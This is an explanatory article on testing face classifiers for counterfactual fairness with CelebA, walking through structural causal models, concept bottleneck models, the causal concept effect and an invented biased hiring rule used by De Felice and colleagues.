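# Counterfactual fairness tests on face classifiers using CelebA and rule-defined attributes

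## CelebA, counterfactual fairness and classifiers that reason through concepts

A face classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns a label, such as smiling or not smiling, or a decision, such as hire or reject. Testing such a classifier for counterfactual fairness means determining whether a person would have received the same decision if one of their traits had been different. Researchers can observe only the person's actual appearance and the decision they received, so they have to compute the alternative from assumptions about how traits, photographs and decisions depend on one another.

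Researchers often run these tests on CelebA, a public dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and some also invent the decision being tested. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) imagined a hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. They wrote the manager's bias as a logical rule over CelebA's labels, trained several classifiers to reproduce the rule's output, and then changed traits inside those classifiers to see how the decision was affected.

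### What CelebA contains

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA to train networks that recognise facial attributes. They drew the images from an existing collection called CelebFaces, and a professional labelling company marked each image for forty attributes and five key points on the face. The dataset has twenty images each of about ten thousand people, with more than eight million attribute labels. Each attribute is labelled yes or no. Anybody could check some of them, such as Eyeglasses, Blond Hair or Wearing Hat, but Pointy Nose and Oval Face are matters of degree, and Attractive is a judgement. Liu and colleagues divided the images by person, so nobody in the test images appears in the training images. They used 160,000 images of eight thousand people to train the networks, 20,000 images of another thousand people to fit the final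 attribute classifiers, and 20,000 images of the remaining thousand for testing.

For a fairness test, the number of labels per face matters more than the number of faces. The tester needs a sensitive trait, a decision, and the traits through which the sensitive trait might influence the decision, all recorded for the same person. CelebA supplies the traits. The decision can be a derived attribute, a new label that a logical rule computes from the existing ones. A few lines of code can then assign "hire" or "reject" to every photograph without further manual labelling. Errors in the original labels carry over into the new one, but the rule that connects them is exact. Researchers have also recombined the labels for purposes other than fairness. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a CelebA task with 256 classes and gave their models only six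 labelled traits to predict the class.

The labels overlap, as traits do in life. When Liu and colleagues grouped the attributes by the weights their network had learned, they found that Attractive and Heavy Makeup were highly correlated. If a classifier selects faces labelled Attractive for hiring more often than others, the reason may be attractiveness, makeup, or something else that tends to accompany both. Counting hires is not enough to determine which.

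### Structural causal models and the do-intervention

The usual tool for telling them apart is the structural causal model, from the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of observable variables. U is the set of background factors, which no variable in V causes. F holds one equation for each observable variable:

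$$V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ are the "parents" of $V_i$, meaning its direct causes among the other observable variables, and $U_i$ are the background factors that affect it. Once the background factors have values, the equations determine the observable variables. The model can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each parent to each variable it directly influences and no cycles.

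A do-intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant, $V_i = v$, and leaves all the other equations alone. In the graph, this removes the arrows into $V_i$ but keeps the arrows out of it. Setting a variable differs from observing it. If women wear heavy makeup more often than men, a tester who selects faces with heavy makeup selects mostly women, and so also selects for other attributes that depend on sex. Under do(Heavy Makeup = 1), the proportion of women stays the same because makeup does not determine sex.

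De Felice and colleagues set out Pearl's three levels of question: what Y is when one observes X = x, what Y becomes when one sets X to x, and what Y would have been in this case if X had been different. The last, the counterfactual, requires the most detailed knowledge of the mechanism because the answer has to hold for one particular person.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) works through such a case with a job applicant called John. Gender A, coded 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, influences an intermediate rating, JE. The rating also depends on a background factor $U_s$, how serious the candidate is. A second background factor, $U_h$, stands for how hard the candidate works. John has a rating of 0.6 and a hiring score S of 0.55. Two simple equations are enough to reproduce the published result:

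$$JE = 0.1A + U_s \qquad\qquad S = 0.7\,JE + U_h$$

The calculation takes three steps.

1. **Abduction.** The tester reasons backwards from what is known about John to his background factors. His rating of 0.6 gives $U_s$ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and his score gives $U_h$ = 0.55 − 0.42 = 0.13. These two numbers describe John himself and stay fixed from here on.
2. **Action.** The tester performs the do-intervention A = 0.
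3. **Prediction.** The tester runs the equations forwards again. The rating falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48.

John would have scored 0.48 instead of 0.55 if he had been a woman. A second applicant, Marie, would have scored 0.72 instead of 0.65 if she had been a man.

A tester who changed only the entry for gender and left the rating at 0.6 would have found nothing wrong, because in these equations gender affects the score only through the rating. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of a loan applicant to explain that if the tester ignores the connections between features, counterfactual fairness reduces to individual fairness, the older requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, also says that a counterfactual sample must include the changes that the sensitive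 attribute causes in other attributes. For a face, that means deciding what else would differ if the person's sex did. This requires what *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes as a choice about which counterfactual worlds to consider, so people can reasonably disagree.

### The fairness criterion

Kusner and colleagues turned the calculation into a definition. Let e stand for the evidence about a person, namely the sensitive attribute A = a and the other observed attributes X = x, and let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction for that person after the do-intervention A = a′. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

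$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid e] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid e]$$

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A can take. The subscript a′ marks the action step. The part after the bar is the evidence for the abduction step, and it is identical on both sides, since both sides concern the same person with the same background. The definition uses probabilities because the evidence may not pin the background factors down completely. In John's case it does, and the equation fails, since 0.55 is not 0.48.

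A predictor satisfies the criterion if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from A to them. Changing A doesn't change these variables, so it doesn't change any prediction based on them. A hiring score that used only $U_s$ and $U_h$ would pass, while one that used the rating would generally fail. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) takes this restriction on variables as its starting point for designing fair models.

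Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer who looks only at the colour of the car therefore overcharges that group without ever using race. In a linear version of the example, an insurer who uses both colour and race can separate the preference for red associated with race from the preference associated with aggression, and the resulting price is counterfactually fair. This matters for faces because a classifier that works from pixels has no field for sex or attractiveness to delete.

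Kusner and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by meeting the criterion. They predicted first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 with every feature included and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair predictors did modestly worse, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. To check which predictors were fair, however, the researchers had to assume that one particular causal model of grades and test scores was true and generate the counterfactual students from it. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and even experiments on every variable could not in general settle which set is right.

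An invented decision removes part of this difficulty, because the experimenters wrote its equation and don't have to guess it. The equations that link the natural traits are still as conjectural as the law school model. For example, the experimenters have to guess whether makeup makes a face more attractive, and by how much.

### One person or the average

Counterfactual fairness must hold for each person, but the main CelebA experiments report the average change in the decision when the experimenter switches a trait from one value to another. Kusner and colleagues point out that the overall probability of a favourable decision can be the same under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) even when half the population is strongly discriminated against and the other half is strongly favoured. For example, if changing a hundred applicants from unattractive to attractive turned fifty rejections into hires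 and fifty hires into rejections, the average effect would be zero even though every decision depended on looks.

If no individual's decision changes, the average over everybody cannot change either, so a nonzero average effect shows that the classifier treats at least some people differently because of the trait. This holds only when the average is taken over the whole population. Among people who share the same observed attributes, average scores can differ by trait even when changing the trait would change nobody's score. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, X = A + U and the predictor depends only on U; suppose it equals U. Among people with X = 3, those with A = 1 have U = 2 and score 2, while those with A = 0 have U = 3 and score 3. The two groups differ by one point, though changing A for any of these people would leave that person's score unchanged.

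### Classifiers with readable intermediate steps

All of this requires variables that a tester can set, and an ordinary image classifier has none. It turns pixels into a decision through many internal values, with no obvious place to switch off the Attractive attribute.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, solved this by splitting the classifier in two. The first stage, g, predicts a set of concepts from the image x. A concept is a human-readable variable such as Smiling. The second stage, f, predicts the decision from the concepts:

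$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The image can influence the decision only through the predicted concepts, which is why this design is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Training one requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer, which CelebA plus a derived attribute provides. Koh and colleagues trained the two stages separately, sequentially or jointly, and compared the results with a standard network. The joint model was slightly better than the standard one at grading arthritis from knee x-rays, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. It was slightly worse at naming bird species, with 19.9 percent of answers wrong against 17.5 percent.

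The basic CBM is flat, meaning that every concept feeds directly into the decision and none feeds into another. Critics regard this as a defect because real-world traits depend on one another, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists the missing dependencies among the limitations of the conventional design.

De Felice and colleagues use two extensions of the CBM for comparison. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. This vector is a mixture of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", weighted by the concept's predicted probability. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduced the stochastic CBM (SCBM), which gives the scores of all concepts a joint normal distribution, so that a change to one concept shifts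 the others that correlate with it. In both extensions, as in the basic CBM, every concept connects directly to the decision.

### Correcting a concept and setting one

Koh and colleagues wanted experts to be able to correct the first stage. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has labelled an x-ray artefact as a bone spur can enter the true value, and the second stage then recomputes the grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Much of the literature still uses "intervention" in this sense, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it as replacing a mispredicted concept with its true value.

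A fairness tester instead takes a face labelled Attractive, for which the model has correctly predicted Attractive, and deliberately sets the concept to a false value, 0. De Felice and colleagues treat correction as a special case of the do-intervention, in which the chosen value is the true one. A correction works if it makes the decision more accurate, but after a do-intervention with a false value there is no recorded true decision to compare with, so the tester checks only whether the output changed.

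Koh and colleagues state explicitly that both operations act on the model, not on the world. They give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it, so correcting the predicted swelling can improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the actual swelling would not cure the patient. Similarly, setting Attractive to 0 inside a classifier shows how its output depends on that value, but not how a human manager would react to a different face.

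Even the narrower finding depends on the internal value matching the trait it is named after. Koh and colleagues recommend estimating this match by measuring concept accuracy on images held back from training. On CelebA, the network of Liu and colleagues predicted Eyeglasses correctly for 99 percent of test images, but Attractive for only 81 percent and Pointy Nose for 72 percent.

The effect of a do-intervention also depends on the type of model. In a flat CBM, setting Heavy Makeup to 1 doesn't change the predicted value of Attractive, even if makeup does make faces more attractive, so the tester gets the action step without the full prediction step. An SCBM does update the other concepts, but it does so by correlation, which is symmetric. If Wearing Lipstick and Male rarely occur together, setting Wearing Lipstick to 1 lowers the predicted probability of Male. A do-intervention on lipstick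 must not have that effect, because it cuts a variable off from its causes and leaves those causes unchanged.

### The causal concept effect

To put a number on the influence of a concept, De Felice and colleagues use the causal concept effect, or CaCE, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a yes-or-no concept C and a classifier whose output on an image I is f(I),

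$$CaCE = E[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

CaCE is the average output with the concept switched on for everyone, minus the average output with it switched off for everyone. Other fields call this the average treatment effect. If f(I) is the probability of "hire", a CaCE of 0.2 means that switching the trait on raises that probability by 20 percentage points on average.

Without the *do* in the formula, one would compare the average output on images with and without the concept, and the result would include the effects of everything correlated with it. Goyal and colleagues showed this with pictures of a single coloured bar and a network that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When 60 percent of the horizontal bars and 40 percent of the vertical bars were red, the plain comparison gave colour an influence of 0.21. The CaCE, which they computed exactly by recolouring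 each bar, was 0.00. The network had learned to ignore colour, and the 0.21 arose only because red bars were more often horizontal. When the shares of red bars were 99 and 1 percent, the network did rely on colour and the CaCE rose to 0.58, but the plain comparison still overstated it at 1.00. They found the same pattern on CelebA. For a classifier that sorted faces into men and women, trained on data in which 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men were blond, the plain comparison gave blond hair an influence of 0.152, while an estimate that used an image-editing network to change the hair gave 0.049.

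Goyal and colleagues change a concept, which changes the image, and the classifier then processes the new image. De Felice and colleagues apply the same formula but change a concept value inside the model and leave the photograph unchanged. The two scores have the same name and scale, but a classifier could score high on one and low on the other.

A tester working with CelebA can intervene on the labels, the predicted concepts or the pixels. To intervene on the labels, the tester takes a face's forty labels, sets Attractive to 0 and applies the hiring rule again. This involves neither a photograph nor a classifier, so the result concerns only the rule, or whatever causal graph the tester has drawn over the labels. Intervening on the predicted concepts tests only the second stage of the trained classifier, since the first has already processed the photograph. To test the whole classifier,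 the tester has to edit the pixels, for instance by removing the glasses or changing the hair colour, and run everything again. This also works on classifiers that don't use concepts, but it requires an editing program that changes only the chosen trait. Goyal and colleagues could not guarantee this for theirs, because a program trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together may add a car when asked for a bicycle.

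## A biased hiring decision built from face labels

Researchers have used CelebA in place of hiring data since at least 2018. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) opens with the example of screening job applications, but no such data was public, so its experiments used the Attractive label as a proxy for an interview invitation "in the world of fame". *Fairness GAN* (2018) treated the same label as a decision that allocates something to people, as hiring and admissions do. In both papers attractiveness was the outcome, and the protected trait was gender or, in some of the *Fairness GAN* experiments, skin tone. Any bias in that outcome came from the annotators, and nobody knew its size in advance.

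De Felice and colleagues gave attractiveness the opposite role, as the cause of the unfairness, and made up a decision to serve as the outcome.

### The manager's two rules

A film role calls for an actor with a pointy nose. The manager who fills it has a strong bias towards applicants who are attractive or heavily made up. De Felice and colleagues turned this story into two derived attributes:

$$\text{Qualified} = (\text{Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick}) \text{ OR Attractive}$$

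$$\text{Should be Hired} = \text{Qualified AND Pointy Nose}$$

The names are a little misleading. Qualified means that an applicant suits the manager's taste, not that they can act. Should be Hired is the decision this manager would make, rather than a fair one. Only the nose requirement comes from the job.

De Felice and colleagues kept eleven of CelebA's forty attributes for the test. The rules use four of them: Pointy Nose, Attractive, Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup. The other seven are Male, Young, Smiling, Oval Face, Wavy Hair, High Cheekbones and Mouth Slightly Open. A smile or an oval face can affect the decision only if it affects one of the four attributes in the rules, for instance by making a face more attractive.

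The rules form a causal graph with five arrows. Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick and Attractive each point to Qualified, while Qualified and Pointy Nose each point to Should be Hired. Attractive has no direct arrow to the decision, and De Felice and colleagues describe the route through Qualified as the only path between the two. This is true as long as Attractive has no causal effect on Pointy Nose. A pointy nose may well influence whether annotators call a face attractive, but that arrow would point into Attractive, and a do-intervention on Attractive removes it.

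The table applies the rules to seven imaginary faces, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last column gives the decision after a tester flips Attractive and leaves the makeup, lipstick and nose labels unchanged.

| Face | Heavy Makeup | Wearing Lipstick | Attractive | Pointy Nose | Qualified | Should be Hired | After switching Attractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
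| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B gets the role without being attractive, because makeup and lipstick together are enough for this manager. E wears lipstick without heavy makeup, and lipstick alone doesn't count. F and G satisfy the manager but don't get the role, because it requires a pointy nose and they don't have one. The bias therefore affects only people with pointy noses who don't wear both makeup and lipstick.

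### The rule's own effect of attractiveness

A tester can use the rules to work out how much attractiveness affects the hiring decision, without a photograph or a classifier. N, M, L and A stand for Pointy Nose, Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick and Attractive, each equal to 0 or 1, and H stands for the decision.

Under do(A = 1) everybody is Qualified, so the manager hires everyone with a pointy nose and H = N. Under do(A = 0) the only way left to be Qualified is to wear both makeup and lipstick, so H = N × M × L. For any one person, the difference between the two decisions is

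$$H_{A=1} - H_{A=0} = N - NML = N(1 - ML)$$

Averaging over everybody gives the rule's causal concept effect:

$$CaCE = \Pr[\text{Pointy Nose AND NOT (Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick)}]$$

Unlike John's hiring score in the earlier example, the manager's rules have no background factors to infer, so a tester who knows a face's makeup, lipstick and nose can work out both possible decisions for that face.

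The difference N(1 − ML) is 1 for some people and 0 for the rest. It is never −1, because being attractive never stops anyone from getting this job. Gains and losses therefore cannot cancel, so the average effect under this rule equals the share of people whom the manager treats in a counterfactually unfair way. The two need not be equal for a classifier trained to imitate the rule, since it may have learned to penalise attractiveness for some faces.

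The derivation also assumes that Attractive can change while everything else stays fixed. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption for CaCE and warn that it can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. None of the four traits in the hiring rules logically excludes another, so every combination in the formula at least describes a possible face.

### A thousand invented applicants

The numbers in this example are made up. Of 1,000 applicants, 280 have pointy noses. Of those 280, 130 wear both heavy makeup and lipstick and 150 do not, so the effect of attractiveness is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 100 of the 130 are attractive, as are 90 of the 150.

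| Applicants with pointy noses | Number | Decision as things are | Attractive set to 1 | Attractive set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup and lipstick, attractive | 100 | hire | hire | hire |
| Makeup and lipstick, not attractive | 30 | hire | hire | hire |
| Not both, attractive | 90 | hire | hire | reject |
| Not both, not attractive | 60 | reject | hire | reject |
| **Total hired** | | **220** | **280** | **130** |

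Of the 220 people the manager hires, 90, like face C in the earlier table, would be rejected if they were unattractive. Another 60, like D and E, are rejected but would be hired if they were attractive. These are the 150 applicants whose outcome depends on attractiveness. It makes no difference for the other 850, either because they have the wrong nose or because their makeup and lipstick already satisfy the manager.

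Simply comparing the hiring rates of attractive applicants and the others gives a much larger number. Suppose half of the thousand applicants are attractive. This is close to the real share in CelebA, where Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, tested a classifier on 40,520 images, of which 20,767 had the Attractive label. The manager then hires 190 of the 500 attractive applicants, or 38 percent, and 30 of the 500 others, or 6 percent. The gap is 32 points, more than twice the true effect. Most of the excess arises because 190 of the attractive applicants in this invented crowd have pointy noses, compared with only 90 of the others, so attractive applicants would be hired more often even if the manager looked only at noses. The others also wear makeup and lipstick less often, which lowers their chances further.

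The rule also affects men and women differently. Wearing makeup with lipstick is another way to please the manager, but hardly any men do. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) found that women account for at least 99 percent of the images with either label. The decision for almost every man with a pointy nose therefore depends only on whether he is attractive.

### If makeup is what makes a face attractive

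So far makeup and attractiveness have been separate inputs, but they are clearly related in CelebA. When Park and He trained a classifier to predict the Attractive label from the other 39 labels, heavy makeup and lipstick generally pushed the prediction towards "attractive". In separate models for women and men, makeup did so for both, while lipstick generally pushed the prediction towards "attractive" for women and away from it for men. Park and He say these are associations and do not establish the causal effect of any trait.

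Suppose, though, that makeup does cause some faces to get the Attractive label, so the graph gains an arrow from Heavy Makeup to Attractive. The effect of attractiveness on hiring is still 15 points, because the do-intervention on Attractive removes every arrow into Attractive, including the new one, and leaves everyone's makeup as it was.

The new arrow changes the effect of makeup. Face A has makeup, lipstick, a pointy nose and the label Attractive. Without the arrow, A keeps that label when a tester sets Heavy Makeup to 0, and the manager still hires A. With the arrow, A may lose the label, and then the manager rejects A.

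We can use the invented applicants to calculate how large this is. Suppose that of the 150 with pointy noses who don't wear both, 30 wear only lipstick and 120 wear neither, and that 20 of the 30 are attractive.

- **No arrow from makeup to attractiveness.** If everyone with a pointy nose wore heavy makeup, the manager would hire the 160 who wear lipstick and the 70 attractive people who don't, 230 in all. If nobody wore it, the manager would hire only the 190 who are attractive. Makeup has an effect of 4 points.
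- **With the arrow.** Suppose 40 of the 100 attractive applicants who wear both would lose the label without makeup, and 20 of the 50 unattractive applicants who wear neither would gain it with makeup. The two totals become 250 and 150, and the effect of makeup rises to 10 points.

A tester who looks only at attractiveness would get 15 points in both cases and miss that the manager's bias had come to penalize people without makeup much more heavily.

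An arrow in the other direction would change the effect of attractiveness. Perhaps attractive celebrities get more on-camera work and so wear more makeup. If 20 of the 100 attractive applicants who wear both would have gone without makeup had they been unattractive, then under do(Attractive = 0) the manager hires 110 people instead of 130, and the effect grows from 15 points to 17. The formula derived above, which holds makeup and lipstick fixed, would leave out the additional 2 points.

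The hiring rule alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the bias. Makeup and attractiveness could be correlated because makeup affects attractiveness, because attractiveness affects makeup, or because both depend on something else, such as a professional photo shoot.

### Two ways to fix Qualified

De Felice and colleagues propose to remove the bias by intervening on Qualified, so that Attractive can no longer affect the decision through it. They then measure the effect of Attractive again. Qualified is binary, so a tester can fix it at 1 or 0.

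With Qualified fixed at 1, every applicant meets the manager's taste, and the decision reduces to Should be Hired = Pointy Nose. In the invented crowd, all 280 people with pointy noses get an offer, the 220 whom the manager used to hire and the 60 whom the manager used to reject for their looks. With Qualified fixed at 0, no applicant meets the manager's taste, so Should be Hired is 0 for everyone, and the 220 people who would have been hired are turned away.

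Both settings reduce the effect of Attractive to exactly zero. Fixing Qualified at 1 gives the production a cast chosen by the only criterion the role requires, whereas fixing it at 0 leaves the production with no cast. The CaCE cannot distinguish these outcomes because it measures whether attractiveness changes the decision, not how many people are hired or why. In the published test, only De Felice and colleagues' own model, which arranges its concepts in a causal graph, reached a CaCE of 0.0 after the intervention. That number would be the same whether the model then accepted every applicant with a pointy nose or rejected everyone.

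A third policy would also score zero. If the manager stopped considering attractiveness but still considered makeup, Qualified would become "Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick". Attractiveness would then have no effect on hiring, provided that it doesn't influence who wears makeup, but the manager would hire 130 people and still reject anyone without makeup. By contrast, fixing Qualified at either value also removes the effect of makeup, since makeup and lipstick act only through Qualified. Anyone evaluating such a remedy would therefore want to see the hiring rate and the effects of the other traits alongside the effect of Attractive.

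Even the better remedy leaves a gap in hiring rates between the groups. With Qualified at 1, the manager hires 190 of the 500 attractive applicants (38 percent) and 90 of the 500 others (18 percent). Counterfactual fairness permits this gap because changing an applicant's attractiveness would not change their nose. Someone who thinks fairness requires similar hiring rates would still object, and would probably also question why the job requires a pointy nose.

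### A bias known exactly, because someone wrote it

Because the experimenters wrote the hiring rule, they can check an auditing method's results against a known answer. A method that reported no effect of attractiveness on the rule's decisions would be wrong.

The right answer describes the rule, but a classifier trained on the rule's output may have learned something slightly different. Park and He report a correlation of 0.80 between Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick, the strongest positive correlation among the 39 attributes they compared. A classifier could therefore ignore makeup, treat lipstick alone as sufficient, and rarely make a mistake. Among the invented applicants, it would be 99 percent accurate, and its only mistakes would be hiring the ten unattractive people with pointy noses who wear lipstick without heavy makeup. Yet with attractiveness set to 0, it would hire 160 people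 instead of 130, so its effect of attractiveness would be 12 points instead of 15. A tester who found 12 would have measured that classifier correctly, and the difference from the rule would come from the training.

The price of the method is that the bias is whatever its author chose to write. Small changes to the logic change the answer a good deal:

| Definition of Qualified | Effect of Attractive in the invented crowd |
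|---|---|
| Attractive | 28 points |
| (Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick) OR Attractive | 15 points |
| Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick AND Attractive | 13 points |

Each of these is a believable description of a shallow manager, and CelebA provides no basis for choosing between them. The choice of a pointy nose as the job requirement matters just as much. If the role required a rarer feature, fewer people would be eligible and the effect of attractiveness would shrink, even though the manager would be just as biased.

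The CelebA scenario also describes its applicants very thinly, with no experience, training or ability to act. The only merit they can have is a pointy nose. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, describes a more detailed synthetic dataset called FairCVs, which combines face images with short biographies and numbers for desirable qualities such as availability and previous experience. Researchers have used it to study how a model trained on biased hiring scores can discriminate through proxies for a protected trait. An applicant in FairCVs can be good at the job and still score badly. The CelebA scenario is detailed enough for checking whether an intervention blocks a path in a graph, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much attractive people benefit in actual hiring.

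### Birds with invented abilities

De Felice and colleagues used the same trick on birds in the same paper, for a different purpose. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for features such as tail pattern and bill shape. The researchers kept the 112 most common attributes and added four of their own. Three are yes-or-no abilities:

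- **Camouflage:** the bird has a spotted, striped or multi-coloured tail or back.
- **Flight adaptation:** the bird has a rounded tail, rounded wings or a medium-sized body.
- **Hunting ability:** the bill is curved, needle-like, spatulate or all-purpose, or it is longer or shorter than the head.

The fourth, survival, depends on how many of these abilities the bird has. Wing shape leads to an ability, which leads to survival, so the dataset has a deeper chain of causes than a list of visible features would. None of these traits is sensitive, so the bird data does not involve fairness. In the paper's accuracy comparison, which used survival as the target, a standard network without concepts scored 60.3 percent, a basic linear CBM 56.8 percent and the causally arranged model 58.1 percent. For CelebA, the target in this comparison was Mouth Slightly Open, a label from the original dataset,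 and the hiring decision was used only in the fairness test.

The bird rules are hard to defend as biology. A bill either longer or shorter than the head counts as good for hunting, so a bird lacks hunting ability only if its bill is about as long as its head and has none of the four named shapes. The published formula for survival is odder. It takes the larger of 2 and the number of abilities, so a bird with no abilities scores 2, the same as a bird with two, and only a bird with all three scores 3. Taking the smaller would give scores of 0, 1 and 2, which may be what the researchers intended. A network can learn either version, so its accuracy would not indicate whether the formula makes sense.

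## Blocking the bias inside a causal concept model

Setting Qualified to a fixed value stops attractiveness from influencing the hiring decision only if it has no other path to that decision. In a flat model, Attractive also feeds directly into the decision. De Felice and colleagues' causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C2BM) instead arranges the concepts in a causal graph. In the hiring graph, Attractive affects the decision only through Qualified.

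### From a photograph to a decision

De Felice and colleagues shrank CelebA's photographs and ran them through ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer network already trained for general image recognition. They used the resulting numbers as C2BM's input for each face. They did this while preparing the data, so ResNet-18 was never adapted to faces or to the hiring task.

An encoder, a small network that does learn during training, turns these numbers into one embedding per concept. Each embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes whatever in the photograph helps to predict that concept. The decision also counts as a concept and has its own embedding. The embeddings serve as the background factors U of a structural causal model. C2BM estimates a person's background factors from the photograph, rather than by working backwards through two equations as in the example of John's seriousness and diligence.

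The rest of the calculation follows the arrows of the graph. A concept without parents takes its value directly from its embedding. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its parents:

$$V_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in pa_i} \theta_{ij} V_j\Big), \qquad \theta_i = r_i(U_i)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the weight on parent j, and σ maps the sum to a probability. Another small network, $r_i$, computes the weights from the concept's embedding. For the hiring decision, the formula has one term for Qualified and one for Pointy Nose, and their weights can differ from one applicant to the next.

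A simple sum can represent complicated relationships if its weights vary. De Felice and colleagues give the example $V_2 = e^{V_1}$. No single weight turns $V_1$ into $e^{V_1}$ everywhere, but a weight of 2.72 gives the right answer at $V_1$ = 1 and a weight of 3.69 gives it at $V_1$ = 2. Similarly, leaving σ aside, no fixed pair of weights can reproduce the manager's AND rule, which yields 1 for a qualified applicant with a pointy nose and 0 for everyone else. Variable weights can, for example by putting a weight of 1 on Qualified when the photograph shows a pointy nose and 0 when it doesn't. The nose would then influence the decision through the weight on Qualified, and the value of the Pointy Nose concept would have no effect. The photograph can therefore affect the outcome without changing any concept value.

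Anyone can read the weights C2BM uses for a particular case, which makes it easier to inspect than an ordinary network, but the weights are not reliable measures of cause and effect. In one of the paper's examples, a small model of lung disease gives a patient a probability of lung cancer close to 1, yet predicts that the patient is not short of breath, because the concept "tuberculosis or lung cancer" has a strongly negative weight for this patient. The graph correctly links that concept to shortness of breath, but the sign of the effect is medically backwards. De Felice and colleagues say they do not claim to recover the true equations, only to approximate their outcomes. The graph therefore determines which concepts can affect which others, while training determines the size and sign of each effect.

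A do-intervention overwrites one concept's value and lets the calculation continue from there. Setting Attractive to 0 makes C2BM recompute Qualified and then Should be Hired. Heavy Makeup stays the same unless the graph has an arrow from Attractive to Heavy Makeup. C2BM also drops any concept that has no chain of arrows leading to the decision. For example, Smiling stays in the hiring model only if the graph connects it to the nose, makeup, lipstick or attractiveness of a face.

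### Training the model

Training requires faces with labels for all the concepts, including the derived ones. The encoder and the weight networks learn together, by adjusting their parameters to make the correct labels as probable as possible. De Felice and colleagues weighted the errors as

$$L = 0.2\,L_{task} + 0.8\,L_{concepts}$$

so the concepts counted for more than the final decision. They also replaced predicted concepts with their true labels at random during training, with a probability of 0.25, so that the later steps would learn to respond to values set from outside. They gave all the concept-based models the same type of concept encoder, a network with a single hidden layer, and chose the size of that layer, the learning rate and similar settings separately for each model and dataset.

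Those random replacements always used true labels, but the fairness test sets false ones, which can produce combinations that are impossible under the manager's rule. The rule makes every attractive applicant Qualified, so no correctly labelled face has Attractive = 1 and Qualified = 0. A flat model given this pair has to extrapolate from combinations it has seen.

### Where the graph comes from

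C2BM accepts a causal graph from any source, including a human expert. De Felice and colleagues also built a procedure for obtaining one automatically. It begins with greedy equivalence search, which looks for the graph that best explains the statistical dependencies among the labels. The search starts with no connections and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the graph's score most until no addition helps, then removes connections in the same way.

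Labels alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow, such as whether makeup makes faces attractive or attractive people wear more makeup. In such cases the search returns a line without an arrowhead, and a large language model is prompted to choose whether changing the first concept would change the second, changing the second would change the first, or neither affects the other. If it chooses the last option, the line is deleted.

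A program usually searches the web and research paper abstracts, cuts the documents it finds into overlapping pieces, and gives the language model the question along with the five pieces closest to it in meaning. For CelebA, De Felice and colleagues used a local set of documents because they could not get suitable ones online. They asked the model each question ten times and kept the most frequent answer.

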